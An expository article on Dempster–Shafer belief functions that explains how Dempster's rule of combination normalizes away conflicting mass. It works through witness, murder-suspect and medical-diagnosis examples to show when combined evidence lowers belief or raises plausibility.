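# Why Dempster's rule of combination can be nonmonotonic: conflict, normalization and withdrawn belief bounds

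## Belief functions, probability bounds and monotonic inference

Dempster's rule of combination merges independent, uncertain reports about a single question. It is the central operation of the theory of belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory. Suppose one witness supports a claim to degree 0.8 and a second, independent witness supports an incompatible claim. The rule can then leave belief in the first claim below 0.8. In deductive logic, by contrast, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added.

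The statistician Arthur Dempster proposed the rule in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) for combining sources of information within a theory of upper and lower probabilities. Glenn Shafer's 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* reinterpreted the lower probabilities and renamed them degrees of belief. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) traces this change to his doctoral dissertation.

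### Frames, masses and the two bounds

The theory starts from a question and a set X of mutually exclusive answers, called the frame. The reasoner assumes that one of these answers is true. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, warns that this assumption can fail. For example, risk analysts work from a list of scenarios, and many industrial disasters have come from scenarios that nobody had listed. Propositions about the question are subsets of the frame, so "the answer is a or b" is the set {a, b}.

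A report on the question takes the form of a mass function m. It distributes a total weight of 1 over the subsets of X and gives none to the empty set:

m(∅) = 0, and the sum of m(A) over all subsets A of X is 1.

A subset with positive mass is a focal set. Its mass supports the set as a whole and does not specify how that support divides among the members. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which every focal set has exactly one member.

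Denœux's example is a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness saw a man, but the investigators know that this witness is drunk 20% of the time. If the witness was sober, the murderer is Peter or John, and if he was drunk, the investigators have learned nothing. They therefore assign a mass of 0.8 to {Peter, John} and 0.2 to the whole frame, and they have no grounds for dividing the 0.8 between the two men.

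An even simpler report will do for most purposes. Let X = {a, b, c}, and let a witness with an 80% chance of being reliable name a:

m({a}) = 0.8, m(X) = 0.2.

A mass function determines a belief and a plausibility for each hypothesis E. Belief, Bel(E), is the total mass of the nonempty focal sets contained in E, which is the mass that is enough to establish E. Plausibility, Pl(E), is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap E, which is all the mass compatible with E. Since a focal set either overlaps E or lies inside its complement, Pl(E) = 1 − Bel(not-E).

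In the example, the only focal set inside {a} is {a} itself, so Bel({a}) = 0.8. Both focal sets overlap {a}, so Pl({a}) = 1. The same reasoning gives Bel and Pl for the other hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a} | 0.8 | 1 |
| {b} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {b, c}, that is, not-a | 0 | 0.2 |
| {a, b} | 0.8 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 |

Belief in a and belief in not-a add up to 0.8 here, whereas probabilities would have to add up to 1. The missing 0.2 is assigned to X and is the chance that the witness is unreliable. An unreliable witness may still have named the right person by luck, so the 0.2 supports neither a nor not-a in particular.

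Spreading the 0.2 evenly over the three answers would give a probability distribution, with about 0.867 for a and about 0.067 each for b and c. But these figures depend on how finely the alternatives are described. If c is split into two possibilities, the even spread gives a only 0.85, although nobody has learned anything new about a. Denœux raises this objection against the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Assigning the 0.2 to the whole frame avoids the problem, because belief in a stays at 0.8 however c is divided.

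Nicholas Smith (2022) illustrates the same contrast with a coin in *Respecting evidence*. Max knows nothing about the coin's bias and then receives a laboratory report that it is fair. If he starts with probability 0.5 for heads, he also ends with 0.5, so the number doesn't reflect the excellent evidence he now has. With mass functions, he starts with mass 1 on {heads, tails}, which gives heads the interval [0, 1]. After the report, he assigns mass 0.5 to each side, and the interval narrows to the single value 0.5.

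Some evidence puts the leftover mass on a smaller set instead of the whole frame. Smith imagines a detective who hears a woman's voice on a recording that has a 10% chance of coming from the crime scene. She should put 0.1 on the set of female suspects and 0.9 on the frame, because if the recording came from another room, it is no evidence that a man did it. If she instead learns that the criminals tossed a biased coin, with a 10% chance of sending a woman and a 90% chance of sending a man, the 0.9 belongs on the set of male suspects. The belief that a woman did it is 0.1 in both cases, but the plausibility that a woman did it is 1 with the recording and 0.1 with the coin.

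### Two readings of the interval

Dempster interpreted the interval [0.8, 1] as bounds on a probability. In the text that Yager and Liu reprinted in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007), he begins with a set of outcomes whose probabilities are known and a mapping that links each outcome to a set of possible answers. For the witness, the outcome "reliable" has probability 0.8 and maps to {a}, and the outcome "unreliable" has probability 0.2 and maps to X. The lower probability of a hypothesis is the probability that the mapping must transfer to it, and the upper probability is the most that the mapping can transfer to it.

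Dempster also identified the probability measures that fit between such bounds. They are the measures obtained by dividing the mass of each focal set among its members in any proportions. In the example, all of the 0.8 must go to a, while the remaining 0.2 can be divided among a, b and c. The probability of a can therefore take any value from 0.8 to 1, including both endpoints, so the bounds are as tight as the report allows.

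Yager (2013), in *Normalization and the Representation of Nonmonotonic Knowledge in the Theory of Evidence*, a paper that dates from 1989, takes over this reading. For Yager a mass function carries imprecise knowledge of probabilities, with

Bel(E) ≤ Prob(E) ≤ Pl(E),

and the width Pl(E) − Bel(E) measures how much uncertainty about Prob(E) remains. A simple kind of inference comes with this. Anyone who knows that a probability lies in [0.8, 1] may also assert that it lies in [0.7, 1]. The second statement is less informative, but it is true whenever the first is. Gaining knowledge, on this picture, means moving to narrower intervals inside the old ones.

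Shafer rejected the interpretation of belief functions as probability bounds. He says he chose the name "belief function" to distinguish his degrees of belief from such bounds, and he was disappointed that people were still debating the matter in the 1990s. *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* gives his standard example, in which a witness called Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have proved reliable 90% of the time, so her testimony gives him a 90% degree of belief. That figure is a real frequency of reliable witnesses, but none of the earlier witnesses had mentioned a tree on his car. There is no long run of similar occasions in which a tree falls on the car with some unknown frequency of at least 0.9. Shafer grants that one can still write down the family of all distributions that respect the bound, but in cases like Betty's he regards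 it as mathematics with no conceptual significance.

Denœux and Smith both side with Shafer. Smith's main reason is simplicity. Belief functions represent total ignorance with one assignment, mass 1 on the frame, whereas probability bounds require the infinite set of all probability distributions. He concedes that every belief function is formally the lower bound of a set of probabilities. But not every such lower bound is a belief function, and Denœux repeats a counterexample. A fair coin is tossed twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The lower probability of heads is 1/2 on each toss. The lower probability of heads on both is 0, since the second toss might always come out opposite to the first. The lower probability of heads at least once is no more than 1/2, since the second toss might always match the first. A belief function with the first three values would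 have to give "heads at least once" a belief of at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1. So the theory of probability bounds covers situations that no belief function can describe, and the two theories are different even where their numbers coincide.

Shafer's argument is strong for testimony but weaker for urns. Smith borrows an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The mass function puts 1/3 on red and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, which gives black the interval [0, 2/3]. The chance of drawing black is definite but unknown, and it does lie in that interval.

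A bound is withdrawn when belief falls below an earlier lower bound or plausibility rises above an earlier upper one. The meaning of a withdrawal depends on how the interval is read. On Dempster and Yager's reading, a drop in belief below 0.8 retracts an earlier statement about an unknown probability. On Shafer's, support for a from all the evidence is now weaker than it was from the first witness's testimony alone.

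### Monotonic entailment

An entailment relation is monotonic when adding premises never cancels a conclusion. If premises P₁, …, Pₙ entail a hypothesis H, then P₁, …, Pₙ, Pₙ₊₁ also entail H for any further premise Pₙ₊₁.

The reason is easiest to see in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each premise Pᵢ is true in some set of worlds Sᵢ, so all the premises are true together only in the worlds in S* = S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ. They entail H exactly when H is true in every one of these worlds, that is, when S* is contained in the set S_H of worlds where H is true. Adding a premise can only remove worlds from S*, so if S* was contained in S_H before, it still is, and H is still entailed.

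Suppose now that the premises about the three suspects are fully trustworthy. A man did it, so the murderer is Peter or John. A blond person did it, and only John and Mary are blond, so the murderer is John. Adding the premise that John was abroad at the time rules out every suspect and leaves S* empty. Because the empty set is contained in every set, the premises still entail that John did it, but they also entail that he did not, and that Mary did. Entailment remains monotonic, but the conclusions are useless because they contradict each other. Denœux observes that when sources give answers with nothing in common, it is no longer tenable to trust all of them, but the entailment relation does not determine which source to drop.

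A premise of this kind, "the answer is in A", corresponds exactly to a mass function that puts mass 1 on the single set A. This mass function gives belief 1 to every hypothesis that contains A and belief 0 to all others, so a hypothesis has full belief exactly when the premise entails it. The report from the witness with 80% reliability differs from a premise only in leaving mass 0.2 on the frame.

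Everyday reasoning is often nonmonotonic. Suppose a neighbour's car is in the drive and her lights are on, so one concludes that she is at home. One then hears that her sister is looking after the house and has borrowed the car. Both facts still hold, but one withdraws the conclusion. The facts never excluded the worlds in which the neighbour was away. One had ignored those worlds as unusual, and after the news about her sister, one has to consider them again. Yager considers this readiness to withdraw an inference when knowledge grows a central characteristic of commonsense knowledge.

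We need a definition of monotonicity for numbers to test whether belief functions behave like logic or like the inference about the neighbour. Yager's definition uses intervals in place of sets of worlds. A combination is monotonic if every interval it yields lies inside the interval that each report gave alone. After the first witness, the interval for a is [0.8, 1]. A second report could raise the lower end to 0.9 and still satisfy the condition, but lowering it to 0.7 would violate it.

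## How Dempster's rule removes conflicting mass and rescales the rest

Two witnesses who name different people are enough to violate this condition. The first is the witness from before, who names a. The second names b and has a 50% chance of being reliable:

m₁({a}) = 0.8, m₁(X) = 0.2

m₂({b}) = 0.5, m₂(X) = 0.5.

### The steps of the rule

Each of the two witnesses is either reliable or unreliable, so there are four cases. If the two reliabilities are independent, the probability of each case is the product of two masses. In each case the answer must lie in the intersection of the two focal sets. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe set out such calculations in a table they call an intersection tableau, with one report's focal sets as rows and the other's as columns.

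| | Second witness reliable: {b}, 0.5 | Second witness unreliable: X, 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First witness reliable: {a}, 0.8 | ∅, 0.4 | {a}, 0.4 |
| First witness unreliable: X, 0.2 | {b}, 0.1 | X, 0.1 |

The top left case is impossible, because the answer would have to be both a and b. Its product, 0.4, is the conflict K. Dempster's rule deletes this mass and divides the other three products by 1 − K = 0.6, so they add up to 1. The combined masses are 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.667 on {a}, 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.167 on {b} and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.167 on X.

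For any two mass functions on the same frame, the conflict is

K = the sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅.

If K is less than 1, the combined mass of a nonempty set A is

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − K),

and the empty set gets mass 0. The symbol ⊕ stands for combination by Dempster's rule. The second formula contains a sum because several pairs of focal sets can have the same intersection. Special cases are much older than Dempster's paper. Gordon and Shortliffe trace the rule for frames with two answers to Johann Heinrich Lambert's *Neues Organon* (1764), and the rule for two reports that support the same hypothesis to Jakob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713).

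The combined masses give the following intervals from belief to plausibility:

| Hypothesis | First witness alone | Second witness alone | Both witnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a} | [0.8, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.667, 0.833] |
| {b} | [0, 0.2] | [0.5, 1] | [0.167, 0.333] |
| {c} | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.167] |
| {a, b} | [0.8, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0.833, 1] |

The combination is not monotonic. Belief in a falls below the first witness's 0.8, and the plausibility of a rises above the second witness's limit of 0.5. Both kinds of withdrawal also occur for b. The intervals for {c} and {a, b}, however, lie inside both of the earlier ones. The witnesses disagree about a and b, but each, if reliable, rules out c.

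Conflict depends on which sets the reports support. In Denœux's murder case, a possibly drunk witness supports {Peter, John} with mass 0.8. The investigators also have a trace left by a blond person, which is informative only if the room had been cleaned before the crime (probability 0.6). If John and Mary are both blond, the second report puts 0.6 on {John, Mary}. The two sets share John, so the product of their masses, 0.48, goes to {John}, and belief that a man did it stays at 0.8. If only Mary is blond, the sets don't overlap and the same 0.48 goes to the empty set. After division by 0.52, {Peter, John} has mass 0.615, {Mary} has 0.231 and the frame has 0.154. The reports are equally strong in both versions, but belief that a man did it drops to 0.615 in the second.

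### The independence assumption

Multiplying the masses is correct only if the reports are independent. The two witnesses are independent if learning whether one is reliable, before comparing their statements, would not change the probability that the other is. Dempster, in the text that Yager and Liu reprinted, concedes that independence is easier to define mathematically than to describe in real-world terms. He says that measurements by different observers with different equipment are often independent, but the opinions of people with overlapping experience are not.

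Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, gives an example in which two witnesses share a source of error. Betty and Sally both testify that they heard a burglar enter his house, but they might both have heard a dog. Combining their testimony directly would treat this one possible mistake as two separate ones. Shafer instead includes the dog in the analysis and combines three independent items, which are his other evidence about a dog, his evidence for Betty's reliability and his evidence for Sally's.

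Belief in a falls below 0.8 whether or not the witnesses are independent, though dependence can change the size of the drop. Denœux points out that each possible joint probability for two sources leads to its own combination rule. With individual reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the probability that both witnesses are reliable could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Deleting that case and rescaling the others gives a belief in a of 0.714 at the lower extreme and 0.6 at the upper one.

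Deleting the conflict also makes the two reliabilities dependent, because anyone who then learns that the first witness is reliable can infer that the second is not. Denœux explains why this is consistent with the original assumption of independence by comparing the reports to coded messages. The code for each message is selected at random, independently of the other. Someone who then decodes the messages can rule out every pair of codes that would make them contradict each other. The independence assumption applies to the selection of the codes, before any pairs are ruled out.

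### The separate effects of deletion and rescaling

In the two-witness example, deleting the conflicting mass lowers belief in a from 0.8 to 0.4, and rescaling raises it to 0.667. The first witness's 0.8 on {a} splits into 0.4 that goes to the empty set and 0.4 that stays on {a}. The same witness's 0.2 on X splits into 0.1 on {b} and 0.1 on X. Deletion therefore removes half of the mass that supported a and none of the mass that the first witness had left uncommitted. Rescaling then multiplies all the surviving masses by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

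Rescaling multiplies every remaining mass by the same factor, so the masses on {a}, {b} and X stay in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1, and rescaling can't change which of two hypotheses has more belief. But it does raise the plausibility of a from its unnormalized value of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is the second witness's limit, to 0.5/0.6 = 0.833. Other rules keep the conflicting 0.4 and assign it elsewhere, for example to the whole frame.

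The disagreement costs the weaker witness more. The probability that the first witness is reliable falls from 0.8 to 0.667, while the second witness's falls from 0.5 to 0.167. Gordon and Shortliffe derive the general formula for two opposed reports. If one supports a hypothesis with mass s and the other supports its negation with mass t, the combined belief in the hypothesis is

s(1 − t) / (1 − st).

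With s = 0.8 and t = 0.5 this gives 0.667, as before. The result is the same whether the second witness names b or merely denies a, because {b} and {b, c} are both disjoint from {a}. In their own example, one rule in a medical system supports infection with the bacterium *Pseudomonas* to degree 0.4, and another counts against it to degree 0.8. Combining the two rules changes the interval for *Pseudomonas* from [0.4, 1] to [0.118, 0.294].

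When the two reports are equally strong, the formula simplifies to s/(1 + s). In Shafer's example, Betty says that a limb fell on his car, Sally says that none did, and each is reliable with probability 0.9. The rule gives each side a belief of 9/19, about 0.474, and leaves 1/19 uncommitted. If both had said that a limb fell, belief that one did would have been 0.99, the probability that at least one of them is reliable. In MYCIN, a medical expert system, equal and opposite evidence cancels to zero. Gordon and Shortliffe prefer Dempster's rule because having strong evidence on both sides is a different state of knowledge from having no evidence. With no evidence, all the mass would be uncommitted, compared with only 1/19 in Shafer's example.

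With more focal sets, several pairs can contribute to K. Gordon and Shortliffe describe a patient with jaundice whose possible diagnoses are hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. One observation supports hepatitis or cirrhosis with mass 0.6, and a second counts against hepatitis with mass 0.7. Together they leave these masses:

- 0.42 on {cirrhosis}
- 0.18 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis}
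- 0.28 on {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer}
- 0.12 on the whole frame.

A third observation supports hepatitis with mass 0.8. The two focal sets that exclude hepatitis each lose 80% of their mass and the other two lose nothing, so K = 0.336 + 0.224 = 0.56. Dividing the remaining mass by 1 − K = 0.44 gives a belief in hepatitis of 0.545, below the 0.8 that the third observation gives it alone. But belief in "hepatitis or cirrhosis" rises from 0.6 to 0.818, even though more than half of the product mass was contradictory.

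### Order and a third witness

The final result does not depend on the order of the reports. Swapping two reports changes neither the products nor the intersections, so the rule is commutative. It is also associative, meaning that the grouping of three or more reports makes no difference, even though the rule rescales the masses after each step. Each rescaling divides all the masses by a common number, and mass on the empty set would stay there through any later combination. Whatever the grouping, the result is therefore the same as multiplying one mass from each report, assigning each product to the intersection of the corresponding sets, and then deleting the mass on the empty set and rescaling once at the end.

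Denœux proves this with the commonality function, Q(A), which is the total mass of the focal sets that contain A. A set A lies inside B ∩ C exactly when it lies inside B and inside C. The sum over pairs therefore splits into a product, and for every nonempty A

Q₁₂(A) = Q₁(A) · Q₂(A) / (1 − K).

Dempster's rule is commutative and associative because multiplication is, and because the values of Q determine all the masses. For a single answer, commonality equals plausibility, because a focal set overlaps {a} only if it contains a. We can use this to check the two-witness example, where the plausibility of a is 1 after the first report alone and 0.5 after the second alone. The combined plausibility is 1 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.833.

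Shafer combined five clues this way to work out which part of his house was built first. Each clue either supported a set of building histories or supported nothing in particular, so there were 2⁵ = 32 products, which reduced to nine focal sets. The clues ranged in strength from 0.98, for a footing that looked like part of the concrete floor, to 0.08, for a neighbour's recollection. All five supported sets had one history in common, so K was 0 and no rescaling was needed. The combined belief that the concrete section came first was 0.98.

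Suppose a third independent witness, also with an 80% chance of being reliable, names a. The masses from the first two witnesses are 0.667 on {a}, 0.167 on {b} and 0.167 on X. Only the new witness's {a} and the earlier {b} contradict each other, so the new conflict is 0.8 × 0.167 = 0.133. After division by 0.867, belief in a is 0.923, and {b} and X each have a mass of about 0.038. Belief in a is now higher than the 0.8 it had after the first witness alone.

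The second witness still has some influence on the result. Without that testimony, the other two would have raised belief in a to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. The following table gives belief in a after each report for three of the possible orders:

| Order of the witnesses | After one report | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, second, third | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.923 |
| First, third, second | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.923 |
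| Second, first, third | 0 | 0.667 | 0.923 |

In the last order, belief in a never falls, but the plausibility of a rises above its earlier limit of 0.5, first to 0.833 and then to 0.962. The order of the reports affects which bounds the reasoner withdraws along the way, but not the final interval.

In the first order, the two steps have conflicts of 0.4 and 0.133, but the conflict among all three reports is 1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.133) = 0.48, which is less than their sum. Denœux therefore also uses Shafer's weight of conflict, −log(1 − K), which can be added across steps. With natural logarithms, the two steps contribute 0.511 and 0.143, for a total of 0.654.

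### Total and near-total conflict

The weight of conflict grows without limit as K approaches 1. At K = 1, every focal set of one report is disjoint from every focal set of the other. No mass is left to rescale, so the formula requires division by zero and the rule gives no result. This would happen if both witnesses were certain to be reliable and still named different people. It cannot happen if either report leaves some mass on X, because X overlaps every focal set.

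There is no natural value to use at K = 1, because the limit of belief in a depends on how each witness's chance of being unreliable shrinks towards zero. If the two chances stay equal, belief in a approaches 1/2. If the first witness's chance shrinks much faster, belief in a approaches 1, and if the second's does, belief in a approaches 0. Other ratios give every value in between.

For the same reason, small changes in the reports have large effects when K is close to 1. The surviving masses are then all tiny, and the result depends on the ratios between them. If the witnesses who name a and b are each reliable with probability 0.99, K is 0.9801 and each name gets a belief of about 0.497. Raising the first witness's reliability to 0.999 raises belief in a to 0.909. The first witness's chance of being unreliable falls from 1% to 0.1%, so the case in which only the second witness is reliable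 becomes a tenth as probable. An increase of the same size in the original example, from 0.8 to 0.809, only moves belief in a from 0.667 to 0.679.

*Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules*, a paper on identifying targets from conflicting reports, describes a related numerical problem. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so dividing by a very small 1 − K can magnify rounding errors and make the results unstable. Using more digits reduces these errors but doesn't improve the estimates of reliability. Distinguishing a witness who is wrong once in a hundred statements from one who is wrong once in a thousand would take a record of hundreds of earlier statements.

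## When added evidence lowers belief or raises plausibility

Dempster's rule withdraws a bound only when the reports conflict. Yager proves this with a notion of entailment between mass functions. He calls a combination monotonic if its result entails each of the original reports.

### Entailment between mass functions

One mass function entails another if we can turn it into the other by moving some or all of its mass from focal sets to their supersets (sets that contain them). For example, moving 0.1 from {a} to X turns the report of the first witness, who is 80% reliable, into that of a witness who is 70% reliable, so the stronger report entails the weaker one. The move only discards information, as when someone weakens "a did it" to "a or b did it".

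If m entails m′, then for any hypothesis E, the interval from Bel(E) to Pl(E) lies inside the interval from Bel′(E) to Pl′(E). Any mass that m′ has on a set inside E came from a subset of that set in m, which also lies inside E, so Bel(E) is at least as large as Bel′(E). Any mass that m has on a set overlapping E goes to a superset of that set in m′, which also overlaps E, so Pl(E) is no larger than Pl′(E).

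Entailment is stricter than the requirement that every new interval lie inside the old one, as an example in *Flexible categorization using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory* (2024) shows. One mass function puts 0.3 on {a, b}, 0.4 on {b, c} and 0.3 on {a, c}. Another puts 0.1 on {a}, 0.2 on {b}, 0.2 on {c} and 0.5 on {a, b}. Every interval from the second lies inside the corresponding interval from the first. But the second doesn't entail the first, because its 0.5 on {a, b} could only stay there or move to X, and the first has just 0.3 on {a, b} and nothing on X. Whether the reasoner has to withdraw a bound depends only on the intervals, but entailment is a convenient way to prove at once that all of them are nested.

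### Combination with and without conflict

Suppose every focal set of one report overlaps every focal set of the other, so that K = 0. By Yager's theorem, the combination then entails both reports. To prove this, take a focal set B of the first report. The rule splits m₁(B) into products m₁(B) · m₂(C), one for each focal set C of the second report. These products add to m₁(B) because the second report's masses add to 1. Each product goes to B ∩ C, a nonempty subset of B, and isn't rescaled because K = 0. Moving these products back to B recovers m₁(B), and doing this for every B recovers the first report. Swapping the roles of the two reports proves the result for the second.

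In Denœux's murder case, when John and Mary are both blond, the combined masses are 0.48 on {John}, 0.32 on {Peter, John}, 0.12 on {John, Mary} and 0.08 on the frame. The first two came from the witness's 0.8 on {Peter, John}, and the last two came from the 0.2 on the frame. Moving each mass back to the set it came from restores the witness's report, so the trace left by a blond person cannot have weakened any conclusion drawn from that report.

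Klawonn and Smets (2013), in *The Dynamic of Belief in the transferable belief model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*, a paper from 1992, describe the same process in the opposite direction. They call one mass function a specialization of another if it results from moving the other's mass to subsets of the sets that held it. Unnormalized combination produces a specialization of each report, even when the reports conflict, as long as the empty set can receive mass. *Flexible categorization* gives a short proof, in which the share of a set B's mass that moves to a set W is the total mass that the other report assigns to sets C for which B ∩ C = W.

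Taking products and intersections only moves mass to smaller sets. Nonmonotonicity arises when normalization takes the mass off the empty set and shares it among all the remaining focal sets. In the two-witness example, all 0.4 of the conflicting mass came from the first witness's support for {a}. Rescaling returns 0.267 of it to {a} and gives 0.067 each to {b} and X, so belief in {a} drops by 0.133, from 0.8 to 0.667.

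Gordon and Shortliffe's formula for opposed reports also covers Yager's example, in which one report supports A with mass α and the other supports a disjoint set B with mass β. Belief in A changes from α to

α(1 − β) / (1 − αβ).

The drop is

αβ(1 − α) / (1 − αβ),

which is positive whenever β is positive and α lies strictly between 0 and 1. Yager states without qualification that belief in A falls, but at α = 1 (with β below 1) it stays at 1.

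Even weak opposition lowers belief in a claim. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) combine support of 0.8 for a claim with opposition of 0.3, and belief in the claim falls to 0.74. They interpret normalization as repeated sampling. On each draw, each source either has decisive evidence or has none, and we discard any draw in which both have it, because they contradict each other. The supporting source has decisive evidence in 80% of all draws but in only 74% of the draws we keep, because it had decisive evidence in every draw we discarded.

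### The exact condition for a fall in belief

When the reports have more focal sets, the same conflict can lower belief in one hypothesis and raise it in another. The following derivation uses only the definition of the rule and gives the exact condition under which belief falls.

The first report's support for E is the mass of its focal sets inside E, which adds up to Bel₁(E). Before rescaling, the second report can change this total in two ways:

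- **Loss, L.** Some of E's supporters lose mass to conflict. L is the sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs in which B lies inside E and B ∩ C is empty.
- **Gain, G.** The second report cuts some larger sets down to fit inside E. G is the sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs in which B does not lie inside E but B ∩ C is nonempty and does.

The mass inside E is then Bel₁(E) − L + G, and rescaling gives

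Bel₁₂(E) = (Bel₁(E) − L + G) / (1 − K).

This is less than Bel₁(E) exactly when Bel₁(E) − L + G is less than (1 − K) · Bel₁(E), which simplifies to

L − G > K · Bel₁(E).

If G is 0, we can divide both sides by Bel₁(E). The condition is then that E's supporters lose a larger share of their mass than K, the share the whole report loses. The first witness's support for a loses half of its mass, while the whole report loses 40%, so belief in a falls.

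The table applies the condition to the two-witness example, where K = 0.4. "Earlier belief" is the belief from the named witness alone.

| Hypothesis | Witness | Earlier belief | L | G | L − G | K × earlier belief | Combined belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a} | First | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.667 |
| {b} | Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| {a, b} | First | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.833 |
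| {a, b} | Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.833 |

The first witness supports {a} and {a, b} to the same degree, and both lose 0.4 to the conflict. But if the first witness is unreliable and the second is reliable, the answer is b. This case adds 0.1 to the support for {a, b} and nothing to the support for {a}. For {a, b}, L − G falls to 0.3, just below 0.32, so belief in {a, b} rises.

Gordon and Shortliffe's jaundice patient is a case with more conflict. The first two observations gave "hepatitis or cirrhosis" a belief of 0.6. The third supported hepatitis and had a conflict of 0.56 with them. Before normalization, the hypothesis lost 0.336 of mass from {cirrhosis} and gained 0.096 that moved from the whole frame to {hepatitis}. Belief in the hypothesis still rose to 0.818, because the net loss of 0.24 was less than 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.336.

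Conflict does not always force the reasoner to withdraw a bound. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* (Cattaneo, 2003) uses a mass function on the frame {a, b} with 0.5 on {a}, 0.4 on {b} and 0.1 on the frame. Two independent reports with these masses have a conflict of 0.4, the same as the two witnesses. Dempster's rule gives 0.583 to {a}, 0.4 to {b} and 0.017 to the frame. The interval for a changes from [0.5, 0.6] to [0.583, 0.6], and the interval for b from [0.4, 0.5] to [0.4, 0.417]. Each new interval lies inside the old one. For b, L − G and K · Bel₁(E) both equal 0.16, so any larger net loss would have lowered belief in b.

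Plausibility has a similar condition. Let D be the product mass of the pairs in which B overlaps E but B ∩ C does not, either because it lies outside E or because it is empty. Then

Pl₁₂(E) = (Pl₁(E) − D) / (1 − K),

and plausibility rises exactly when D is less than K · Pl₁(E). Without rescaling, plausibility could never rise. In the two-witness example, no focal set of the first witness excludes a, so D is 0 and the plausibility of a is bound to rise above the second witness's limit.

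### How far belief and plausibility can move

To calculate L and G, we need to know all the focal sets. Cattaneo proves a lower limit on the combined belief that requires only the earlier belief and the conflict:

Bel₁₂(E) ≥ (Bel₁(E) − K) / (1 − K).

The proof follows from the exact formula because L counts only some of the conflicting pairs, so it cannot exceed K, and G cannot be negative. The mass inside E before rescaling is therefore at least Bel₁(E) − K. The same limit holds with Bel₂(E) in place of Bel₁(E), and belief can't be negative, so the combined belief is at least the largest of the three values. Cattaneo notes that no higher limit is possible if we know only the two beliefs and the conflict.

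The two-witness example reaches the limit, since (0.8 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.667. All of the conflict comes from support for a, so L = K, and the second witness adds no support for a, so G = 0.

Cattaneo's proof covers any joint distribution of mass over pairs of focal sets that agrees with the two reports, not just the product of their masses, so it also applies to dependent sources. For the two witnesses, the limit also equals the combined belief in a at both extremes of dependence, where that belief is 0.714 and 0.6 respectively.

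A belief of 0.9 can fall no lower than 0.889 when K is 0.1, and no lower than 0.8 when K is 0.5. It can fall to 0.5 when K is 0.8, and to 0 when K is 0.9. Once K is as large as the earlier belief, Cattaneo's formula gives zero or a negative number, so it does not rule out a fall to 0. For example, if the second witness were certain to be reliable, K would be 0.8 and belief in a would drop from 0.8 to 0.

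Applying the limit to not-E gives a matching upper limit on plausibility. Since Pl(E) = 1 − Bel(not-E),

Pl₁₂(E) ≤ 1 − (Bel₁(not-E) − K) / (1 − K) = (1 − Bel₁(not-E)) / (1 − K) = Pl₁(E) / (1 − K).

So combination can multiply the plausibility of a hypothesis by at most 1/(1 − K), and cannot raise it above 1. The first witness alone gives b a plausibility of 0.2, and the combined value of 0.333 reaches the maximum of 0.2/0.6. The plausibility of c also starts at 0.2, but it falls to 0.167 because the second witness counts against c as well.

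A belief of 1 stays at 1 under any conflict for which the rule is defined. If Bel₁(E) = 1, Cattaneo's limit is (1 − K)/(1 − K) = 1 for every K below 1. This happens because all the focal sets of the first report lie inside E, so their nonempty intersections with other sets do too. For the same reason, a plausibility of 0 stays at 0. Cattaneo points out that once there is any conflict, only beliefs of exactly 1 are safe in general. The formula for disjoint sets confirms this, because a suitable opposing report can lower any belief strictly between 0 and 1.

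The same property makes a mistaken certainty permanent. Suppose an early report puts all its mass on {a, b}, and a later witness with a 99% chance of being reliable names c. The conflict is 0.99, but after normalization all the mass is still on {a, b}, so belief in c remains 0. More such witnesses would not change this.

### Unavoidable and avoidable withdrawals

Sometimes two reports conflict so strongly that no belief function can keep all of their lower bounds. Cattaneo shows that this happens whenever Bel₁(E) is greater than Pl₂(E) for some hypothesis E. Keeping all the bounds would require a belief of at least Bel₁(E) in E and at least Bel₂(not-E) = 1 − Pl₂(E) in not-E. These add up to more than 1, but belief in E and belief in not-E can total at most 1. In the two-witness example, belief in a would have to be at least 0.8 and belief in not-a at least 0.5, so any method that produces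 a belief function must give up at least one of these bounds.

*An Interpretation of Belief Functions by means of a Probabilistic Multi-modal Logic* (2011) calls preserving earlier beliefs "belief conservation" and considers it desirable. Its own combination rule does not combine reports when conservation is impossible.

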